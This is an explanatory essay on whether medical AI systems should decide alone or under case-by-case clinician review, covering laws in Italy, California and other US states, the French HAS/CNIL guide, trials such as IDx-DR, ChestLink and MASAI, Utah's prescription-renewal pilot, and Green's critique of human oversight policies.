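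Patient groups agree that human protection matters, but they don't all ask for a doctor at every step. In its manifesto on the ethical use of AI in care, the French federation of patient associations, France Assos Santé (2025), calls on these associations to contribute a "humanist voice" that guarantees human protection. Its president, Gérard Raymond, also describes AI as a decisive tool for earlier and more precise diagnosis. This position is compatible with case-by-case review by a clinician, but it would fit a panel with patient members at least as well.

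### Laws that reserve the decision for a professional

Italy has put the principle into national law. Law 132 of September 23, 2025 allows AI systems to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but under Article 7 the decision "is always left to" those who practice the medical profession. The same article gives patients a right to know that AI is in use.

Another paragraph of Article 7 forbids AI to "select and condition access" to health services according to discriminatory criteria. This could apply to a program that chose patients for extra nursing by predicted spending, if the choice put a protected group at a disadvantage. Having a doctor approve each enrollment wouldn't fix this, because the doctor would never see the equally ill patients the program had left out. A hospital could therefore comply with the article's rule about the doctor's decision and still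 breach its rule about access.

The wording is also unclear about triage. In many emergency departments, including Italian ones, a nurse assigns the urgency level. If "the medical profession" means only doctors, a nurse who accepts the software's recommendation may not be the decision-maker the law requires. A court could read the provision more loosely, or treat triage as an organizational step that comes before the medical decision. Under the second reading, the rule would not cover the step that determines how long the woman waits.

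Before paying for a treatment, a health insurer may check whether it is medically necessary. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

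SB 1120 lets insurers use software to gather records and suggest an answer. Insurers can argue that software may also approve requests by itself, since the prohibition covers only denials, delays and changes. This makes sense, because a patient whose treatment is approved has little need of protection from the insurer. But the physician who signs a denial works for the insurer and has usually never met the patient. The law therefore requires a licensed physician to consider the individual case, but doesn't ensure that the physician has the knowledge that comes from examining the patient.

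Other US states have since adopted related rules:

- In Texas, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to review the records it creates, and tell their patients about it, since September 2025.
- Illinois has barred AI from making therapeutic decisions by itself in psychotherapy since August 2025. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts.
- Since mid-2026, an Arizona insurer that wants to deny a claim as medically unnecessary has needed a medical director to review it individually and exercise independent judgment.

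In 2022, China's health authorities took a similar approach to online care, prohibiting AI software from replacing the doctor or generating prescriptions automatically. These laws all keep a role for the professional, but they differ in what the professional has to do. Arizona requires independent judgment, which goes further than a duty to review a record and is harder to check.

### The French guide

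A joint guide from France's health authority (HAS) and data protection authority (CNIL) sets out the principle in more detail than these laws do. It is written for hospitals, clinics and doctors in private practice. The authorities consulted the public on the draft from March 5 to April 16, 2026, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), a notice from the legal department of AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals. They adopted the final guide on November 18, according to Frapin's *IA en santé* (2026), and published it on November 27.

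The draft held that the law does not at present allow software to make a decision about a patient's care by itself. Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions only in limited cases, and Renner and colleagues found that none of them applied. No French or European text expressly authorizes automated decisions in care or recognizes the use of AI in care as a substantial public interest. They considered consent generally a poor basis for processing personal data in this setting. They concluded that the professional looking after the patient must supervise every care decision made with AI.

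Under this reasoning, automation is prohibited mostly because no law permits it, and Parliament could pass one. Renner and colleagues called for a democratic and ethical debate about screening programs in which nobody would review the cases that software had cleared.

The draft recommended adjusting supervision to the risk. For decisions with a significant effect on care, such as those leading to an invasive procedure, it recommended that a person review every result from the software. For non-clinical uses, it recommended checking only sensitive cases or those with a known risk. It didn't cover clinical uses with small effects, such as a tool that suggests when to repeat a routine blood test. Triage would probably need full review, because the draft gave the prioritization of care as an example of a decision with significant effects.

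The draft also held that supervision remains essential however well researchers have validated a system. This is its main disagreement with people who would let some validated systems decide alone. Renner and colleagues think good results may justify organizing supervision more lightly in future, but don't yet permit a hospital to do so.

The draft recommended that hospitals explicitly guarantee doctors the right to depart from a system's suggestion. It also recommended that internal protocols specify the alert thresholds and who is responsible for what. Its example of a suitable rule was that no diagnosis or decision to withhold treatment should depend on an AI system's judgment alone.

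The final guide still requires a doctor in private practice to validate each decision made with the tool's help, according to Loupia (2026) in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*. The doctor must also train to use the tool and check that it has a CE mark, which shows it meets EU requirements. Teston (2026), in *IA en santé*, likewise describes human supervision as central to the guide, with professional duties and responsibilities unchanged.

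HAS and CNIL did change the structure. The draft ranked its contents in four levels: legal obligations, standard recommendations, optional advanced recommendations, and habits to adopt in every case. The final version has eleven sheets, each setting out the law and then practical principles, some of them marked as priorities. Le Fil IA's *La HAS et la CNIL publient un guide commun de onze fiches* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports 72 principles, 25 of them priorities. HAS and CNIL wrote the draft for hospitals that had already chosen a tool, but in the final guide they also ask hospitals to consider whether they need one. A hospital writing its own protocol should therefore check the draft's details, including the 100% figure, against the November text.

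The final guide recommends informing patients and getting their agreement before making voice or video recordings or taking photographs. A doctor who uses software to transcribe a consultation should therefore ask first. According to Teston, the guide doesn't state a general duty to obtain specific consent for every use of AI.

The guide combines existing legal obligations with advice and creates no new obligations. The legal force of each statement therefore depends on its source.

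| Rule | Origin | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Software may not make a significant care decision alone without a legal basis | GDPR | Yes |
| Doctors may not give up their professional independence | French public health code | Yes |
| Professionals must report serious incidents involving medical devices | French public health code | Yes |
| Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems | AI Act | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 |
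| A person reviews all results in high-impact uses | Recommendation in the February draft | No |
| Doctors record disagreements with the software and their reasons | Recommendation in the February draft | No |

The guide is advisory, but the draft noted that its standard recommendations might serve as a reference in an audit, a hospital certification or a lawsuit. Since September 2025, HAS's certification of hospitals has included two criteria on AI. A hospital that ignored the guide might have to explain why to an inspector or a judge, even if it broke no law.

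### When the doctor and the software disagree

Suppose the woman with the headache has her CT scan in a French hospital. The scan-reading software estimates a 2% probability of bleeding and marks the scan as normal. Her emergency doctor knows that the pain peaked within seconds and that her neck is stiff, and so asks a radiologist to look again. The radiologist sees a faint trace that could be blood and orders another scan to examine the arteries.

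The doctor is free to do this, and under the draft's recommendations the hospital would keep a record of it. The patient's file would contain the software's result, in a separate section and marked as coming from AI. It would also show that the doctor did not follow the result and what the doctor did instead. If the hospital had a procedure for disagreements, the doctor might add the reasons, here the sudden onset and the stiff neck. The software would log the date, time, case, result and user.

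French hospitals generally keep a patient's file for 20 years after the last visit, but the AI Act's minimum for a high-risk system's logs, once that duty applies, is six months. If staff copied only "scan normal" into the file and the hospital deleted the logs after six months, nobody could later establish what the doctor had seen on the screen. Keeping the software's annotations and images in the file, as the draft recommends, would prevent this.

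If the second scan shows a burst aneurysm, the software missed a life-threatening bleed. A professional who learns of a serious incident involving a medical device must report it to the French medicines agency, the ANSM. EU device law can treat an incident as serious even if it only might have caused harm, so a doctor who catches the error may still have to report it. A single miss within the manufacturer's declared error rate is harder to classify. Renner and colleagues encourage doctors to tell the manufacturer even if the event isn't reportable to the agency.

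If the trace is a flaw in the image, the software was right and the woman had an unnecessary scan. The hospital doesn't need to tell anyone outside, but it should still count the case. Renner and colleagues suggest collecting disagreements internally to look for biases in the software. Suppose doctors overrule the tool 80 times in a year, and later tests support the doctor 30 times and the software 50 times (invented figures). A hospital that recorded only the 30 would conclude that its doctors should trust the tool less, while the full count might lead it to examine why they overruled the tool so often. Even the full count would omit bleeds that both the doctor and the software missed, so the draft also recommends regular audits of false negatives.

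The woman may learn much less than the file contains. The draft proposed three levels of information:

- All patients get a general notice, for instance on a poster in the waiting room.
- Patients whose care involves a particular tool get a standard sentence in their report, giving the software's name and version and the doctor who supervised it.
- Patients facing a specific risk, for instance because their care rests mainly on an AI prediction that no human can check against other clinical data, may get a full explanation beforehand.

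She would probably receive the first two. She would learn from the model sentence that a doctor supervised the software, but not that the doctor and the software disagreed. A HAS patient leaflet (2026) explains only that professionals must inform patients when they use AI in their care. Article L4001-3 also covers the algorithm's interpretation where relevant, and a result that contradicts the reason for her next scan seems relevant. She can also ask to see her file, but she would need to know that it contained something worth reading.

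A patient deciding whether to have another scan needs to hear about the disagreement between the software and the clinician, as well as the expected benefits. The draft's advice on tone doesn't help here, because it recommends explanations that focus on those benefits and avoid words that could cause anxiety. A better explanation would be: "The software didn't find a bleed, but we think there may be one, and this scan will help us find out."

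### If the signature is empty

Supporters of requiring a clinician's decision want someone who examines the patient, considers the software's suggestion and is prepared to defend the result. Critics object that the requirement may produce only a signature, but supporters can answer that a doctor who signs without looking has not met their standard. Renner and colleagues also argue that human intervention must go beyond simple validation, and that the person needs training and all the information and resources required for the task.

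This answer preserves the principle but makes it more expensive, because hospitals have to pay for clinicians' time as well as their signatures. Hospital staff also lack training. Le Fil IA cites an Ifop survey of 1,051 French hospital workers from June to September 2025, in which 32% used generative AI through personal tools and only 6% had received training. A law that leaves the decision to the doctor does little for the patient if the doctor has never learned when the tool fails.

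The rules can also discourage independent judgment by accident. If a doctor has to write a justification for disagreeing with the software but can agree with one click, agreeing is easier on a busy night. A written disagreement may also look bad later if the software was right. The draft partly avoids this by encouraging professionals to document their decisions in general, including when they depart from the recommendation. A hospital could go further and ask for one short clinical reason whether the doctor agrees or disagrees. If the doctor agrees that another patient's scan is normal, writing "no blood seen, gradual onset" would take a few seconds and show that the doctor had considered more than the score.

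### If there is no doctor to sign

Where no doctor is available, the requirement could mean that patients get no decision at all. Renner and colleagues recognize that AI can compensate for care that no professional provides, which they call a palliative role. Yet their draft's rule against fully automated decisions makes no exception for it.

Supporters of case-by-case review have two reasonable replies. A doctor elsewhere can decide by telemedicine, which preserves the doctor's duty and the chance to ask questions but loses part of the physical examination. Another professional can decide instead, if the law allows. California accepts any licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, while the Italian wording may require a doctor. The Californian approach is easier to defend for a remote clinic staffed by an experienced nurse, because the nurse has seen the patient, has professional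 duties and can answer questions.

If neither a remote doctor nor a qualified nurse is available, the arguments for a clinician are much weaker. Dignity and trust are good reasons to prefer a doctor's decision to a program's, but they hardly justify leaving someone with a treatable disease undiagnosed. Supporters could still set conditions, such as requiring that the program send uncertain cases to a clinician and that patients know no person has reviewed their result, but they would then have accepted that software may sometimes decide alone.

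## The case for letting some validated systems decide alone

Anyone who accepts that software may decide where there is no doctor has to explain why it shouldn't also decide where there is one, if it does the job at least as well. Advocates of autonomy, who don't want to automate medicine in general, argue that for some narrow tasks, such as recognizing a normal chest X-ray, requiring a clinician to approve every output leaves patients worse off.

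### What it costs to review every output

The argument applies only to validated systems. Researchers must have tested the software on patients like those it will serve, compared its answers with a reliable reference, and found it at least as good as usual care. Usual care includes tired doctors, long waits and people who are never examined. A tool that misses 10% of cases may be an improvement on a service that misses 20%, even if it looks dangerous compared with a perfect doctor.

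Human review delays results, and the delay can matter more than the minutes a clinician spends on the review. Software can assess a photograph of the eye while the patient is still in the clinic. If a specialist has to confirm the result, the patient may hear days later and have to come back. Review also uses staff who are needed elsewhere, since a radiologist confirming normal images isn't reading the scan of someone with a suspected tumor.

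A reviewer can also add errors. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct outputs. Review then reduces errors only if *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

Human reviewers find it harder to improve on software that is more accurate. If the software is wrong for 20 of 1,000 patients and the reviewer corrects half of those errors, review removes 10 errors. But if the reviewer also overturns 2% of the 980 correct outputs, review adds about 20 errors, and the total rises from 20 to about 30. To break even, the reviewer would have to overturn no more than about 1% of the correct outputs. If the software is wrong for only 5 patients in 1,000 and the reviewer still corrects half of the errors, that limit falls to about 1 in 400.

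This formula counts all errors equally, but a reviewer who causes 20 unnecessary repeat scans and prevents 10 missed cancers may be well worth having. The formula also doesn't provide the rates at which a hospital's own doctors correct or introduce errors, which can only be measured by experiment.

### Dividing the cases

In a July 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, proposed a way to avoid duplicated work, which they call role separation. In the press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), RSNA, the radiology society that published the editorial, quotes Rajpurkar as saying that radiologists don't know when to trust the software and when to trust themselves. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar contrasts automation bias with automation neglect, in which radiologists dismiss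 the software's valid findings.

Under role separation, the doctor and the software do different work instead of judging the same image together. Rajpurkar and Topol describe three arrangements:

- The software prepares the case, for example by summarizing the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist interprets the image, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
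- The software handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others, and they share the rest.

Only the last arrangement, case allocation, lets software decide alone. A screening program might clear the normal images and send a radiologist only the abnormal ones. The two authors don't support complete automation, and they want hospitals to pilot each arrangement and publish the results. They also suggest a separate clinical certification for AI systems, because a safety approval doesn't show that a product works well in a particular hospital's routine.

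In case allocation, the software selects the cases that no doctor will see, so if it is confidently wrong about an image, that image never reaches a radiologist. Average accuracy can hide these errors. A hospital considering this arrangement needs to know how many of the cleared patients are ill, and how seriously.

### Eye screening and normal chest X-rays

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, often before the patient notices anything, and this damage can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first device allowed to give a screening result for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member in an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient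 to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind the device, and his colleagues tested it at ten US primary care sites. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease, and compared the software's answers with those of a specialist reading center that used more detailed images. Of the 819 participants they could analyze, 198 had more than mild disease and should have seen a specialist. The software detected about 87% of them, missing 25, and correctly cleared about 90% of the other participants.

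The software met both minimum targets the researchers had set in advance, 85% for detection and 82.5% for correct clearance. But they didn't compare it with eye doctors working in ordinary conditions, so the trial is better evidence that the software meets a fixed standard than that it matches usual care.

A later randomized trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes came closer to testing the argument about delay. One group had an autonomous AI eye examination on the spot, and the other received some education and a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. The other 78% went unexamined in that time, so a specialist's accuracy couldn't help them. The trial didn't measure whether the screening saved anyone's sight, and about a third of the patients whom the software referred didn't see a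 specialist.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to issue final reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest. Danish researchers tested the software on existing X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. It would have signed off 130 of them, of which 120 were normal and 10 showed some abnormality, including one that the researchers classed as critical.

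The software caught over 99% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had identified about 72%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, who may leave out findings that don't matter for the patient's care. The software would also have saved little work, because the 120 correct reports covered only 8% of all the X-rays. A less cautious threshold would save more work but miss more disease. The researchers used old images, so nobody's treatment depended on the result.

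European certification allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink, but as the French authorities interpret the GDPR, a French hospital would break the law by using it as designed.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot goes further than the two imaging tools because renewing a prescription authorizes treatment. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions through a chatbot. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

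The service covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (192, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the AI can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

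The contract reduces human review in steps. According to Healthesystems, a doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase, in which the company checks 10% of cases, and a third phase in which it checks random samples.

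After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing every request, despite its reputation as autonomous prescribing. Utah has nevertheless continued to expand the program. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported that by October the state had four AI pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on.

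Doctronic's results for the first five months show what full automation might have done. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals. The first doctor questioned six or seven of these, and about two were approved by neither doctor. The AI escalated the other 28 requests to a clinician, and doctors considered about nine of these escalations too cautious.

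These figures are encouraging, but the test was weak. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, and a case counted as a success if either doctor approved it, which favors the software. The state has started an independent review. The sample is also small for judging rare harms. If none of 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That might help patients whose requests it escalated unnecessarily, but the retuned system would differ slightly from the one the doctors had checked.

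After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system. The state had no robust evidence of benefits, since it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

Doctors objected both to the technology and to how the state made the decision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was approving every renewal. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

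Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five-member board overseeing the program consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. Utah has since created a joint working group with the medical board. The phased design is sensible, but because Utah plans to remove doctors from individual decisions, it has even more reason to include them in judging whether the system is ready.

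### Breast screening and the MASAI trial

The strongest trial evidence for reducing human review comes from breast screening in Sweden. Radiologists still read every woman's images in that trial, so it didn't test software deciding alone.

In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

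Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The final results, published in January 2026, added interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers matter because they include tumors that the readers missed, and they tend to be aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues found the following in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

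| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported screening if it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore passed the test, but the trial didn't establish that it prevents interval cancers. Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancers is accurate as a count (82 with AI support, 93 without), but chance could explain the difference.

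The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The percentages correspond to about 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. A later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

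MASAI is good evidence that software can take over much of the second reader's work. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, told AJMC that this could free radiologists for other tasks and might shorten waiting times. Removing the only remaining reader is a different step, because that radiologist may be catching cancers that the software scored low.

An earlier Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, came closer to testing that step. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Using the AI's reading alone would have led to the detection of 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. But radiologists discussed every flagged examination before deciding whether to recall the woman, so even this result better supports letting software clear women alone than letting it also decide whom to recall.

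A direct test would randomly assign women with the lowest AI scores to have their scans read by one radiologist or none, and count interval cancers. It would need to be very large because few of these women have cancer.

### Where there are few doctors

Software already helps diagnose patients in places with few specialists. Rural health workers in Nigeria have used an app called Ubenwa to look for signs of birth asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen, when no medical expert was available. In remote parts of India, image-reading software has helped to detect malaria where trained microscopists are scarce. A law that allowed such tools only under an expert's supervision would forbid them where they are most needed.

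Suppose a district has no eye doctor and 1,000 people with diabetes, 50 of whom have eye disease that needs a specialist. Software that performed as well as IDx-DR did in its trial would find about 44 of the 50. Without it, most of them might not be diagnosed until their sight began to fail. But the software would also refer about 95 people without serious disease, so the nearest eye clinic would have to see about 139 patients. If the clinic could see only 40, screening would produce a waiting list and a great deal of worry. The benefit of autonomous diagnosis is therefore limited by how many patients clinics can treat.

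Some legal scholars propose moving human oversight from the clinician to the state. They base the proposal on the human right to science, which includes a right to benefit from scientific progress. Public authorities would certify and regulate a medical AI system before anyone used it, and provide legal remedies for people it harmed. A health worker could then act on its results without waiting for a specialist.

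This is a better rule for such places than a requirement that nobody can meet. But it depends on a regulator with the staff and data to test software on the local population, and a country short of doctors may be short of those too. Several countries could share the testing, or a national authority could accept a foreign approval if the supplier first tried the system on local patients. Without local testing, people in poor districts could end up with software validated only on people in rich ones.

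### Conditions for dropping full review

In the February 2026 draft of the French guide, Renner and colleagues call for a public debate and list further conditions that would all have to be met before software could clear patients without review.

A hospital or clinic would have to adapt the way it organizes care to suit the software. It would need a properly calibrated system, with suitable limits on false negatives and false positives, and continuing quality control to track the rate of false negatives and the consequences of false positives for patients. The country would need an organized strategy that didn't widen inequalities in care. Professional councils, the medical specialties concerned and patient representatives would have to give their opinions. Another question in the draft is whether the state should compensate patients for erroneous results without proof of fault.

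The hardest of these conditions to meet may be measuring false negatives once doctors no longer review the images. If one in every 1,000 cleared patients is ill, a radiologist who rereads 500 cleared images has a 61% chance of finding no errors. The hospital therefore has to reread a large sample or find out what later happened to its patients. The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers because they followed women for two years. A service that can't follow its patients this way isn't ready to stop reviewing their images.

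The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the Commission's central idea to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and receive fuller authorization only after proving safe in real use. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a product's life, stronger enforcement powers and a public source of safety information on each device.

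HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that early use would take place with health providers that could show they were ready for AI. Manufacturers would have a process for reporting declining performance and could be fined for breaking the rules. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*, the Commission also proposed that systems able to plan and act with little supervision should be shown to perform well over time before they take on more complex work, much as clinicians are.

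Under the British plan, a system could gain more independence, but the Commission hasn't endorsed removing clinicians. Its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, said patients want AI that supports clinicians and doesn't replace them. The University of Cambridge's ai@cam argues in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that an AI-enabled health service shouldn't mean machines making more decisions. The government has yet to respond.

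Public research for the Commission found a tension between accuracy and human oversight that neither country has resolved. In workshops with 78 people, participants made accuracy their top priority but also considered human oversight critical. The two may be compatible for most current tools. If human review made a particular tool's decisions less accurate, however, the public would have to choose between them or accept oversight that doesn't involve checking every case.

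### Small groups, changing performance and shared faults

A system can be validated overall and still fail a small group of patients. The IDx-DR trial included 198 people with disease that needed referral. If ten of them had belonged to one minority and the software had found all ten, its true detection rate in that minority could still be as low as 74%. Advocates can fairly point out that individual doctors have rarely had their accuracy measured in any group, but a doctor can notice that a patient is unusual and ask for help. Software should therefore decide alone only for groups in which researchers have tested it adequately, and pass other patients to a clinician. That would protect those patients from an untested tool but also deny them its benefits, so developers need a deadline for collecting the missing data.

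Performance can also change once a system is in routine use, as Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in British hospitals, told the MHRA. A clinic may buy a different camera or begin to serve older patients, or the manufacturer may update the model. A hospital can catch much of this by regularly running test cases with known answers and comparing patients' outcomes with those in the original trial. Someone also has to decide in advance how bad the results must be before the hospital switches the system off, because managers who depend on the software will be tempted to wait for more data.

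The objection about scale is harder to answer. A faulty update can reach every hospital using the product on the same day, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients. If software screens 10,000 people a day and an update raises its error rate from 1% to 3%, it will make 200 extra errors a day, or 1,400 by the time a weekly check is done. Manufacturers can limit the damage by releasing updates to a few sites first, and they can correct a fault everywhere at once, which is impossible with doctors' habits. But a hospital still needs enough staff to take over when the system stops. If it has dismissed the radiologists who used to read normal X-rays, it may feel forced to keep using software it no longer trusts.

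Given these objections, fairly few tasks are suitable. Screening for diabetic eye disease is a good candidate because the question is narrow, the disease usually develops slowly, the patient returns for another test, and many people otherwise get no examination. Emergency triage is a poor candidate because a nurse is already in the room and can look at the patient. Mistakes can also be fatal. If software wrongly gives the woman with the headache a low priority, she may die before any audit or second test finds the error.

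## The case against relying on a required human reviewer

Keeping a nurse in charge of triage protects the woman with the headache only if the nurse notices when the software is wrong. Skeptics doubt that people do this reliably enough for a law or a hospital to depend on it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this argument in detail.

### Why reviewers may fail

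Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk scores used in US courts and child protection. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasize that people must keep the discretion to depart from the software's output, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

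Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. His criticism therefore applies to case-by-case review, but not to a panel that re-examines past cases.

He argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions protect few people, because most high-stakes government systems already leave the final decision to a person. An organization can also avoid the restrictions by adding an employee who approves everything. A right to ask for human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it.

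Giving the reviewer real discretion doesn't solve the problem if the reviewer uses it badly. Green cites London police officers who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges have often overruled risk scores, frequently to detain people whom the software recommended releasing.

Policies on meaningful review usually expect reviewers to be free to disagree with the system, to understand it and to consider all relevant information. Judges are already free to disagree. Explanations of an algorithm's output have generally not helped people use it better, and have sometimes made them trust wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

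Green thinks human review fails partly because of the task itself. Organizations often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The rules can also be contradictory. Green points out that software can't improve decisions without changing some of them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score, while upholding one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score.

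This argument applies only partly to medicine. A radiologist may be better than the software overall and use it to catch the occasional finding they miss. A later scan may also show them whether they or the software was right. Green also acknowledges that child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that human review works, but it doesn't prove that it can't.

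### How review can make a bad system acceptable

Green's second objection is that a promise of human review can quiet criticism of a system without correcting its faults. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to the algorithm's limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. An organization that argues this way can credit the software for good results and blame the reviewer for bad ones, a problem known as the moral crumple zone.

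The US care-program algorithm is a plausible medical example. A manager could have claimed that the primary care doctors who considered its referrals were a safeguard, although they couldn't see the faulty label. In such cases, Green advises correcting the algorithm or stopping its use.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name this kind of reassurance after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Humanwashing means mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look good without disclosing its possible downsides.

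Critics of required human review object especially to the word "loop". In engineering, a control loop carries information from a sensor to a controller and instructions back to a machine, and a person can be part of that circuit. In ordinary speech, keeping someone in the loop just means keeping them informed. A hospital that says it has a doctor in the loop might mean that the doctor controls the decision or only receives a copy of it.

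Wilson and colleagues go too far when they reject the "human in the loop" metaphor for all deployed decision systems, since an automated insulin pump does contain a control loop. They also don't measure how common humanwashing is. But they usefully advise anyone who hears the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports the claim.

### Vigilance as a safety barrier

Even a conscientious clinician has limited attention. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. If scan-reading software is wrong on one scan in 200 and a radiologist reads 80 scans per shift, the radiologist will encounter an error about once every two and a half shifts. If the manufacturer halves the error rate, the radiologist will encounter one about every five shifts.

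Better software makes fewer mistakes, so reviewers get less practice at catching them. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can also erode the expertise people need to oversee it, because they do less of the work themselves.

This is a reason not to make vigilance the main safety barrier, but review can still help as an additional one. If the software misses 20 bleeds a year and reviewers catch half, 10 patients are still harmed. Improving the software so that it misses only 10 would achieve the same result without depending on anyone's alertness, and reviewers might catch some of those 10 as well.

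### What Green would require instead

Green wants government agencies to justify both the algorithm and the proposed human oversight before using either, a process he calls institutional oversight. He isn't proposing to let algorithms run without people.

An agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the software is. If not, it would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. To be trustworthy, an algorithm needs rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, a valid measure of the outcome, and openness about its code, training data and development. The standard rises with the stakes. Green combines the two considerations as follows:

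| | Little need for individual discretion | Great need for individual discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | People decide without the algorithm |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Software makes most or all decisions | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit |

Screening for diabetic eye disease might belong in the lower left cell if the software is well validated. Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions there worse, a view close to that of the advocates of autonomy. Deciding whether to operate on an unruptured aneurysm belongs in the right-hand column because it depends on what the patient wants.

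The agency would have to test people and software together if they will be used that way. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these tests suggested that decisions would improve and that people could carry out the oversight. It would also need a plan for monitoring how people and the algorithm perform in practice.

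The agency would then publish its justification and seek approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

A hospital would have to adapt this plan, since members of the public can't read CT scans and a small hospital can't run trials of every product it buys. A national regulator could require manufacturers to test their software with clinicians, and each hospital would then check that its conditions were similar to those in the tests. The plan also treats human decisions as the default without requiring equal proof that they are good, which is a serious weakness where patients wait months for a specialist or never see one.

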